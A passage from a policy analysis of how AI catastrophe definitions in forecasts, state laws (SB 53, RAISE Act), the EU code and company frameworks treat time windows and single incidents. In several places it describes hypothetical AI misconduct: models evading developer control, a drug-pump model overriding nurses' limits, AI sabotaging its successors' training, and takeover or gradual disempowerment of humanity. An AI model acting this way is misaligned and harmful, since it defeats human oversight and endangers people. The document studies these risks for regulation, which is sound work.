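Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

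| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' three periods add up to almost 40 percent, not 30, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.)

The two groups' estimates are close over a thousand years, mostly because the definition covers a wider set of outcomes and only partly because the horizon is longer. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it is less than five times as high. Extending the horizon to 3023 lowers the ratio to 1.3.

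Some of the remaining disagreement is about what kind of harm to expect. The concerned group gave a 12 percent chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.02 percent. But the sceptics gave a 4 percent chance that people's misuse of AI would make life miserable by then, compared with the concerned group's 2 percent. A question about extinction alone would leave out the outcome that worries the sceptics more.

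The horizon still matters because the groups expect change at very different speeds. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. But the median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Sceptics expected delays from robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that still need people. A forecast that stops at 2100 covers nearly all the danger that the concerned group expects, but ends centuries before the change that the sceptics expect.

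Agreement about the next thousand years is weak evidence of what will happen, since nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such a period, and many participants stressed how little they trusted their own. It is better evidence about the debate, because reporting only the 20 percent and 0.12 percent figures makes the sceptics sound much less worried than they are.

### Takeover without mass death

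Forecasting questions often use deaths and economic output partly because the alternatives are hard to define. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg says the team first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, which includes dystopias with no way out. After interviewing experts, the team "struggled to get satisfying resolution criteria" for an unrecoverable dystopia, and found the destruction of humanity's long-term potential even harder to define. Their advisers who were concerned about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

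Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definition probably covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He sees no reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover. AI systems might kill billions of people but leave the rest alive and run a booming economy, so neither the population nor world output would fall below the limits. They might also kill hardly anyone. In one of his examples, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property and eventually earn nearly all the wealth and power.

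Rosenberg answered that the definition seemed to capture much of the risk that this study's concerned participants had in mind. As a check, the team had also asked participants to estimate the chance that more than 60 percent of people would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent in the sceptical group, so the gap remained large. But this check also counts deaths, so it can't show how forecasters would judge a takeover in which few people die.

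The team tried to ask about takeover directly with its question about AI replacing humans as the main force in the world. Rosenberg calls this question "highly imperfect". People who freely chose to follow the advice of trustworthy AI systems might count as displaced, and it isn't clear what the answer should be if people and AI merge. Greenblatt suggested asking whether AI systems that don't represent people's interests control most resources. One sign of this would be that the systems could easily kill or torture people. He later added a condition about whether anyone had intended these systems to be humanity's successors, and regretted that the wording had to be so complex.

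Forecasters interpret a vague question in slightly different ways, so their median answer means little. Counting only deaths and economic losses makes the question precise enough for the median to be meaningful, but leaves out outcomes that many researchers fear most. The institute's choice of the precise measure seems sensible for a first study, but readers will be misled if they take its figures for the whole risk from AI.

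### Thirty years and five years

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. RAND, a research organisation, carried out the assessment in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which describes these risks as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale".

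That gives a time horizon, but no window within which the deaths must occur and no minimum number of deaths. It leaves room for slow harms, and the entry for AI mentions "human disempowerment" as a possible result, alongside damage to social, economic and political systems. But without a window or a minimum, two analysts could disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened.

Willis and colleagues give some hazards a return period. The largest kind of volcanic eruption occurs about once in 15,000 years, which is a 0.2 percent chance over a thirty-year period. They give no number for AI because they call the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and find little evidence or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on.

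Thirty years is long enough to include most of the AI scenarios that researchers discuss, but some catastrophes could begin within that period and cause deaths only after it. Suppose people permanently lose control of AI in year 28 and begin to die in year 45. An assessment would include this catastrophe if it dated catastrophes by their point of no return, but not if it dated them by their deaths. Officials would have good reason to prefer the first method, since they could prevent the catastrophe only before people lost control.

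*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that covered only the next five years. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The survey defined a catastrophic outcome as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "authoritarian lock-in".

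If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 percent for the concentration of power. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts still put the chance above 10 percent for five risks and below 5 percent for none.

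These estimates are far higher than the tournament's, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The tournament's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths and has no equivalent of the survey's $100 billion damage threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so an AI failure could count as catastrophic in the survey without coming close to threatening civilisation.

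The choice of experts probably matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that its participants are specialists without a forecasting record, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. It also acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues add that the parts of their scale may not match in severity, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

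This survey uses the same five-year period for forecasting events and for counting their harm. It therefore excludes harm after late 2030, even if the cause comes earlier and most of the damage comes later. An expert who expects AI to put a third of people out of work by 2040 might therefore give unemployment a low rating. The survey partly makes up for this by including intangible harms, since a permanent concentration of power could count as soon as it happens, before it has killed anyone.

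### Which scenarios each definition counts

The table applies these definitions to the three AI scenarios.

| Definition | Sudden takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Accumulated disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: 1% killed by an event of under ten years | Yes, if the attack kills 1% | No, unless a fast wave of deaths follows | Only if the event starts with the collapse |
| Tournament: 10% killed within five years | Yes, if the attack kills 10% | No, unless a fast wave of deaths follows | Only if the collapse kills 10% in five years |
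| Rosenberg and colleagues: extinction or a million-year collapse that begins by 2100 | Only if hardly anyone survives or the economy never recovers | No, unless it ends in extinction or collapse | Only if survivors never rebuild |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: wider bad outcomes by 3023 | Yes, if half of humanity dies or life becomes miserable | Only if people become miserable or die | Yes, if half of humanity dies or life becomes miserable |
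| Willis and colleagues: civilisation set back within thirty years | Yes | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Saeri and colleagues: 1 million deaths, $100 billion or major intangible harm by late 2030 | Yes, if it happens by then | Only if a severe loss of influence comes by then | Early damage may count, but a later collapse doesn't |

A takeover that kills few people meets neither of the definitions that count only deaths, even if it takes only a week. Gradual disempowerment meets the fewest definitions, because it need not kill or impoverish anyone. Only the two that mention something besides deaths, money or misery can cover it, and they are also the vaguest.

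Whether accumulated disruptions count under Steinhardt's rule can depend on when the event is taken to have begun. In Kasirzadeh's perfect storm, the harms build up for about fifteen years before the blackouts of 2040. If a historian dated the catastrophe from the blackouts, it would be a fast event, and the rule would count it if enough people died. But a historian could also date it from the first wave of job losses. It would then have lasted more than fifteen years, and the rule would exclude it even though the same number of people died.

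## Laws that define catastrophe by a single incident

Under California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, only harm from a "single incident" counts toward a catastrophe. The laws don't specify a number of days or years within which people must die, so companies, regulators and perhaps courts will have to decide how long an incident can last.

### California's definition, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, a risk is a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets every condition in the table.

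| Condition | Effect |
|---|---|
| The risk is "foreseeable and material" | Companies must consider harm that hasn't happened yet |
| The company's model would "materially contribute" to the harm | The model can be one cause among several |
| More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or property losses would exceed $1 billion | Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies |
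| The harm arises "from a single incident" | Nobody can add up the harm from separate incidents |
| The model does one of three listed things | Other kinds of failure don't count, however many people they kill |

The three listed acts are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; and evading the control of the model's developer or user. The law excludes risks from information people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

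Much of SB 53 depends on this definition. Companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, then follow it. They can leave out any risk that doesn't meet the definition. Companies can be fined up to $1 million for failing to publish documents, report incidents or follow the framework, but the law doesn't make them pay for the catastrophe itself.

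### How "scheme, or course of conduct" disappeared

In July 2025 the bill still covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The committee's amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50 but kept this phrase.

The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups objected that the definition was contradictory because it listed a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct, and said that this was "vastly expanding the scope of the bill". The first objection is weak, since the word "or" meant that any one of the three was enough. But the groups were right that the extra words made the bill broader.

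By 5 September only "single incident" was left. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in a second analysis that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed several definitions and made other changes to address opposition concerns. It gave no reason for this cut. At a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The cut was most likely a response to the Chamber, which objected to exactly the deleted words in its July letter and no longer mentioned them in its September letter, which the committee quotes at length.

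The cut may have put some large frauds outside the law. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent tricks 200,000 people out of $10,000 each over a year, for a total of $2 billion. Theft by false pretence is on the law's list, and the July wording would have easily covered this as a "scheme". Under the final wording, the company could argue that there were 200,000 separate incidents of $10,000 each.

### Three tests of the wording

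In the first test, a model that nobody is supervising hacks into a chemical plant and releases a toxic gas, which kills 60 people in the nearest town in one day. This meets the definition because a single incident kills more than 50 people and the model has carried out a cyberattack.

Speed and scale aren't enough to meet the definition, though. Suppose instead that a model that directs ambulances sends them to the wrong places by mistake during a heatwave, and 60 people die that day. The model hasn't helped to make a weapon, committed anything like murder or escaped anyone's control, so the deaths would fall outside the definition even though they came from one incident.

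In the second test, one recurring fault causes 60 deaths over a year. About every six days, a model that runs drug pumps in hospitals overrides a limit set by a nurse, and a patient dies. The overrides arguably count as evading the user's control, so the result depends on how "incident" is defined. If the fault is the incident, there has been one incident with 60 deaths. If each override is an incident, there have been 60 with one death each, all far below the threshold.

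The law doesn't define "incident", but the narrower reading seems more likely. People don't usually call deaths in different hospitals and different months a single incident, and when legislators remove words from a bill, courts often infer that they didn't want to cover what those words described. The July wording might also have left this unclear. California's law on harassment defines a course of conduct as a series of acts that show "a continuity of purpose", and a faulty pump controller may have no purpose.

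The company would still have to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about each death it discovered from the pumps, and the office would include the reports in a yearly summary. SB 53 has a separate category, the "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. But the company would not have had to plan for such a fault in its framework, which covers only catastrophic risks.

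Wiener faced a similar difficulty at the September hearing. Asked for the worst outcomes he had in mind, he mentioned weapons and attacks on banks or the power grid, then models that had tried to get children to kill themselves. Such deaths happen one at a time, in separate conversations. Wiener said that a death like this is catastrophic for the family but "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

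The third test case is a decade in which people lose influence and nobody dies. It meets almost none of the law's conditions. Influence isn't property, no single incident takes it away, and companies and officials who willingly hand over decisions haven't lost control of a model in the law's sense. If the federal government lawfully automated its army, which is one of the steps Duvenaud worries about, the law would exclude that risk entirely.

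Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct", or even deleting the single-incident clause, would not change this result, because the law would still count only deaths, injuries and property losses.

### New York, Illinois and a bill that failed

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, and had no single-incident clause. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor compromised on a version that used much of California's text.

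The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, "arising from a single incident". It became chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 (New York Insurance Association, *Bills on the Move*, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compromise roughly halved the number of victims New York's definition required, but it ruled out adding up victims across incidents.

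Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The audits take place whether or not there has been an incident, so they could in principle reveal a slow problem if the auditors look for it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also by Wiener, was looser. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack "or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. It also covered similar losses from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to which models it covered,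 not to how it counted harm.

The table applies each definition to the chemical plant, the drug pumps and the decade of lost influence.

| Definition | 60 deaths in one day | 60 deaths in a year from one fault | A decade of lost influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if 60 deaths are "mass casualties" | Possibly, if a person who did the same would be grossly negligent | Very unlikely |
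| RAISE Act as first passed | No, unless at least 40 more people suffer serious injury | No, for the same reason | No |
| SB 53 after the July 2025 amendments | Yes | Possibly, as a "course of conduct" | No |
| SB 53 as signed, and the RAISE Act as amended | Yes | Probably not | No |

### Speed and permanence in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It concerns "systemic risk", which the act defines as a risk from the most capable models that has a significant impact on the European market and can spread widely. That impact can come from harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Neither the act nor the code requires a systemic risk to involve a minimum number of deaths or a single incident.

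The code also lists features that contribute to a risk being systemic, including harm that could arrive faster than people can respond and harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. A risk needn't have every feature, so a slow but irreversible harm could qualify, as could a fast one that people can repair. This comes much closer than the American laws to recognising a permanent loss of influence.

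In practice the difference may be smaller. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they have a good deal of discretion over which ones they identify. The code describes loss of control as people being unable to direct, change or shut down a model. A society could lose its influence even while every model still obeyed its owner, and a company could reasonably conclude that this risk was someone else's responsibility.

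The code would handle the drug pump case better than SB 53, because nobody would have to decide whether 60 deaths were one incident or 60. But the code sets no numerical threshold, so two companies could disagree about whether the same fault was a systemic risk.

### How reinsurers decide what counts as one event

Insurers have argued about what counts as a single event for much longer than AI lawmakers have. An insurer that covers thousands of homes buys reinsurance, which pays its losses from any one catastrophe above an agreed amount. The contract therefore has to define where one catastrophe ends and the next begins, as hydrologists do when they require a minimum gap between storms.

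Many contracts do this with an hours clause, which groups losses into one event only if they happen within a set number of consecutive hours. Common limits are 72 hours for a windstorm or an earthquake and 168 hours (one week) for a flood. The insurer can usually choose when the period starts, as long as two periods don't overlap, so it can pick the period with the largest losses.

Suppose a flood lasts ten days and costs an insurer $30 million a day, and its reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $100 million per event. If the whole flood counted as one event, the loss would be $300 million and the reinsurer would pay $200 million. Under a 168-hour clause, one event can include only seven days of losses, or $210 million, so the reinsurer pays $110 million. The other three days cost $90 million, too little to claim as a second event. The clause therefore reduces the insurer's recovery by $90 million.

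A longer period doesn't always help the insurer. Suppose the contract also capped the payment for each event at $50 million, and the flood lasted fourteen days. The insurer would collect $100 million if the flood counted as two week-long events, but only $50 million if it counted as one.

The COVID-19 pandemic led to litigation over these clauses. After the British government closed schools and nurseries in March 2020, nurseries claimed for lost business from their insurer, Covéa. Covéa tried to recover part of the cost from its reinsurer, UnipolSai, under a contract with a 168-hour clause. UnipolSai argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and capable of causing physical damage, and that the clause in any case limited recovery to one week of lost income.

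The High Court in London decided for Covéa on both points in 2024, and the Court of Appeal dismissed UnipolSai's appeal later that year. The courts held that the steep rise in infections in the weeks before the closures could count as a catastrophe, even though the disease spread from person to person and damaged no buildings. On the hours clause, the High Court held that each nursery's loss occurred when it had to close. If a nursery closed within the chosen 168-hour period, its losses from the closure after that period also counted.

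The court thus counted a slow financial loss as falling within a short window by dating it from when it began. Lawmakers could treat some AI harms the same way. If an AI-run cyberattack destroyed a hospital's records on a Monday and patients died over the next two years because of it, all the deaths could be counted as harm from Monday's incident. SB 53's wording seems to allow this, since the harm must arise from a single incident but can continue after it.

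Defining catastrophe by a single incident works only for harm with a clear beginning. A nursery closes on a particular day, but the drug pumps have 60 such days, and a slow loss of influence may not begin on any particular day.

### Reporting deadlines

New York's RAISE Act keeps a 72-hour rule for reporting incidents, as MultiState notes. This is the time a company has to report a safety incident after learning of it, and it has no effect on how much harm counts. It is easy to confuse with the hours clause in a reinsurance contract, which sets a window, usually also 72 hours for a windstorm, that determines which losses count.

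California gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Deadlines in the European code range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

Suppose a company learns on the morning of 1 June 2027 that its model escaped control the previous autumn and that people have been dying as a result ever since. The company must report this by the morning of 4 June in New York and by 16 June in California. The report may need to cover eight months of deaths, and the length of each state's deadline doesn't affect which deaths are included.

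Short deadlines help with sudden harms because officials may still have time to respond. They are less useful for slow harms, where the hard part is noticing them. Each of the pump deaths might look like an ordinary medical complication, and a company's 15-day deadline doesn't start running until someone there discovers otherwise.

### The case for the clause

The best argument for the clause is that sudden harm is easier to prove. Suppose 3,000 hospital patients a year normally die of the complication that the faulty pumps cause. Chance alone would typically move that yearly number up or down by about 55 (the square root of 3,000), so 60 extra deaths spread over a year could easily go unnoticed. An average day has about eight such deaths, so nobody could mistake 60 extra deaths in one day for chance.

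Causes are also harder to separate over long periods. A company can test a model before launch to see whether it could help someone release a pathogen. But whether the model would contribute to a loss of public trust over ten years depends on other companies, on governments and on how people choose to use it. A definition that included such harms might lead companies to write long documents but take few useful precautions. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar point in July, writing that a focused safety plan would be more effective.

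Another argument for the single-incident definition is legal certainty, since a company that faces a fine for not following its own framework ought to know what the framework must cover. Other laws, including those on medical devices, employment and consumer protection, already deal with many slow harms.

### The case against it

These arguments would be stronger if SB 53 made companies pay for the harm they caused. Courts need strong proof of causation before they award damages, but SB 53 mostly requires companies to assess risks in advance and publish their plans. A law can require a company to plan for a recurring fault without proof that the fault has killed people.

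Investigators can also trace deaths over many years to a single fault. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. These occurred in separate crashes over about a decade, so no single crash would have come near a threshold of 50 deaths under a single-incident rule. An AI model's faults might be easier to trace than the switch's fault was, if the company keeps the model's logs.

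The clause also leaves some uncertainty because SB 53 does not define "single incident". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether two planes that struck 17 minutes apart were one occurrence or two. Some insurers were bound by wording that grouped together losses from a "series of similar causes", so they owed for one occurrence. Nine others had used a form that did not define "occurrence", and in 2004 a jury decided that they owed for two. A company that relies on SB 53's wording could face the same uncertainty over two cyberattacks on the same afternoon.

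The committee's own analyses give another reason for doubt. They explain why AI companies should disclose what they know by citing two examples from the experts whose report shaped the bill: tobacco companies hid the link between smoking and cancer, and energy companies privately predicted irreversible harm from their products. Neither harm came from a single incident, so under a law worded like SB 53, a tobacco company could have published a full account of its catastrophic risks without mentioning cancer.

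Lawmakers could cover the 60 pump deaths and the $2 billion fraud by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, "from one incident, or from the same fault or scheme within any twelve months". Companies and regulators would sometimes disagree about whether two failures had the same cause, but engineers already have to answer that question when they fix a fault. The definition would still not cover a fault that killed 40 people a year, or a loss of influence.

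SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to reconsider its single-incident clause on their own initiative.

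## Time periods in risk thresholds, threat models and company frameworks

California's SB 53 defines how much harm makes a catastrophe, but lets companies decide what likelihood of catastrophe to accept. A risk threshold limits both the likelihood and the severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance of criminals doing a certain amount of economic damage. To apply such a rule, a company needs to specify the period the chance covers and the period over which it counts the damage.

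### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

AI companies instead rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require further safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, requires the company to add safeguards before it releases a model that can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model has an ability. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many people want to carry one out and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts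 would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm and work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Testers would check whether a model has reached that level.

The time horizon analysts choose affects whether they demand safeguards. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a deadly attack over ten years, but only 0.02 points over the first year, because weapons take time to build. If the limit is 0.1 points, analysts will demand safeguards if they look ten years ahead, but not if they look only one year ahead. The testers receive only a list of abilities, so they can't tell which horizon the analysts used.

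### Limits per flight-hour and per reactor-year

Other industries set risk limits per unit of time. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost far more than they are worth. Behrens and Özcan write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the chance of reactor failure is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and that the chance of a large release of radiation is below 1 in a million.

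None of these limits caps the total risk from an industry. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year with a failure rate exactly at the aviation limit would have one such failure every twenty years on average, and a fleet that flew twice as many hours would have one every ten.

The American limit on reactor failure can serve to convert a yearly chance into a thirty-year one. For one reactor that runs exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one failure in thirty years is

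1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30 = 0.003

or 0.3 percent. A hundred such reactors run for 3,000 reactor-years in the same period, so the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3000 = 0.26

or 26 percent. This assumes that every reactor runs at the limit for all thirty years, that the yearly chance never changes, and that failures are independent of one another. A design fault common to all the reactors would break the last assumption. In the extreme case where all hundred always failed together, the chance of any failure in thirty years would be only 0.3 percent, but it would mean a hundred failed reactors.

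AI fits these assumptions less well than reactors do. Many products run on the same few models, and the yearly risk may rise as models improve. A yearly risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years, compared with 0.1 percent if it stays constant.

### Why shorter periods need stricter numbers

Koessler and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a threshold for a shorter period should be stricter, because a shorter period covers less of the total risk. If the years are independent and equally risky, a limit of 1 percent over thirty years corresponds to 0.033 percent in a single year. A company that shortened the period to one year but kept the limit at 1 percent would accept a 26 percent risk over thirty years.

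The same logic applies when regulators divide a risk by cause. For rocket launches, American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' yearly business cycle, and they note that short periods are easier to assess. But they worry that a 12-month threshold would leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop.

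A stricter limit doesn't solve this problem, because it still excludes harm that comes after the period ends. Suppose a company releases a model in January 2027, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use it to build a weapon and kill thousands of people in 2030. The chance of those deaths within 12 months of release is zero, so this risk passes any 12-month limit. Tightening the limit works for a reactor because each year of operation is about as risky as the next.

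If the company repeated its assessment every year, it could discover the danger in 2029 and withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it couldn't recall one that people had already downloaded. The assessment of a downloadable model therefore has to look far enough ahead at release to cover the whole delay before harm occurs.

### How companies define severe harm

OpenAI has two frameworks with different definitions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements such as SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI (2026) wrote when publishing it that the older *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

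Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. The table uses the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

| Framework | Harm that counts | Window | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None | None |
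| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | "A single incident", with no length of time | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, with no number | None | None |
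| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | "Catastrophic" outcomes, with no number | None | None |

None of the five definitions specifies a time period. This omission matters most when a definition sets a numerical threshold. An AI fault that killed 300 people a year would reach "thousands" of deaths in its seventh year, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether deaths should be added up over that many years.

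OpenAI does consider speed when it chooses which risks to track most closely. Its criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework, require that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. A slow but permanent loss of influence could meet this criterion. It would probably fail another, that tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for harm, because such a loss depends so much on how people choose to use AI. A slow, repairable harm fails the speed criterion, even if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars before people repair it.

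One of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to describing a point of no return. It covers AI systems that could permanently raise the chance of a future catastrophe through sabotage, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. The decisive harm is the fall in humanity's prospects, as in Greaves's preferred definition, and the deaths may follow at any time. Another threshold covers new biological or chemical weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. That comparison is vaguer than it seems because the pandemic's toll depends on how many years one counts.

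The companies are much more precise about time when they describe how fast AI improves. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace, so that two years of progress at the normal rate happen in one. The companies are probably more precise about research because they can observe their own, whereas much of the harm from a model happens where they can't see it.

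Anthropic also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. That schedule doesn't determine how far ahead the company looks, since a company could review its models every week and still consider only the next 12 months.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, and environmental and geopolitical risks. It then describes risks along seven dimensions.

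| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause the harm? |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding at something or by failing? |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause the harm? |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause it, or several that interact? |
| Linearity | Does it follow step by step, or through feedback and cascades? |
| Reach | Does it stay with those involved or spread to outsiders? |
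| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect? |

Time is not among them, so speed appears only in the names of two of the risks. Linearity and order do not capture it either. Feedback can work slowly, as in gradual disempowerment, or fast, as in Chin's example of a small disruption that sets off rapid failures across a global supply chain. His example of a second-order effect is political instability after mass unemployment, which might take months or decades.

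Chin's dimensions leave out time, although he cites other schemes that include it. One lists the timeframe and reversibility of each harm, and the European code includes "high velocity". The omission matters because Chin uses his dimensions to choose safety measures. He suggests checking who a company's customers are for deliberate misuse, and investigating past failures for accidents. A time dimension would similarly distinguish threats that need an automatic shutdown from those that need decades of consistent records.

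### Time in probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to break an accident down into steps and estimate how likely and how harmful it would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) requires assessors to record a time horizon, for example "1 year or 5 years", for all the final probabilities. The company frameworks have no such horizon.

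Assessors choose from a set of probability bands, most of which cover a tenfold range. An event with a 0.5 percent chance per year belongs in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Over five years its chance is about 2.5 percent, which puts it in the next band up. Two assessors who agreed about the danger could therefore report different levels of risk if they chose different time frames.

The six severity levels run from at least one death to at least 500 million, but they set no window for counting deaths. Since the outcome has to occur within the assessment's time frame, the time frame also serves as the window. A process that killed a million people a year would reach the fourth level in a one-year assessment and the fifth in a five-year assessment.

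Wisakanto and colleagues' fourth level for unemployment requires at least 12 million people to be out of work "for a year or more". This combines a quantity with a minimum time, as a threshold for human influence should. Their method also reports the highest risk found for each group of AI abilities or effects, not the average, so several mild fast threats wouldn't lower the reported risk for a group that includes a severe slow one.

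### A sample threat-model entry

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for such models to give a likelihood and a severity for each step from a hazard to the harm. They could also give the timing of each step. The table shows an example for each of two hypothetical threats, with invented numbers.

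| Field | Sudden threat: an engineered virus | Slow threat: services that only AI can run |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A company releases a model that helps non-experts make a dangerous virus | Ministries hand tax, benefits and courts to AI and stop training staff |
| Severe harm | 1 million deaths | Staff can't run most essential services without AI |
| Latency | 3 years from the model's release to the first infection | 4 years from the first contracts to the first service that staff can't run |
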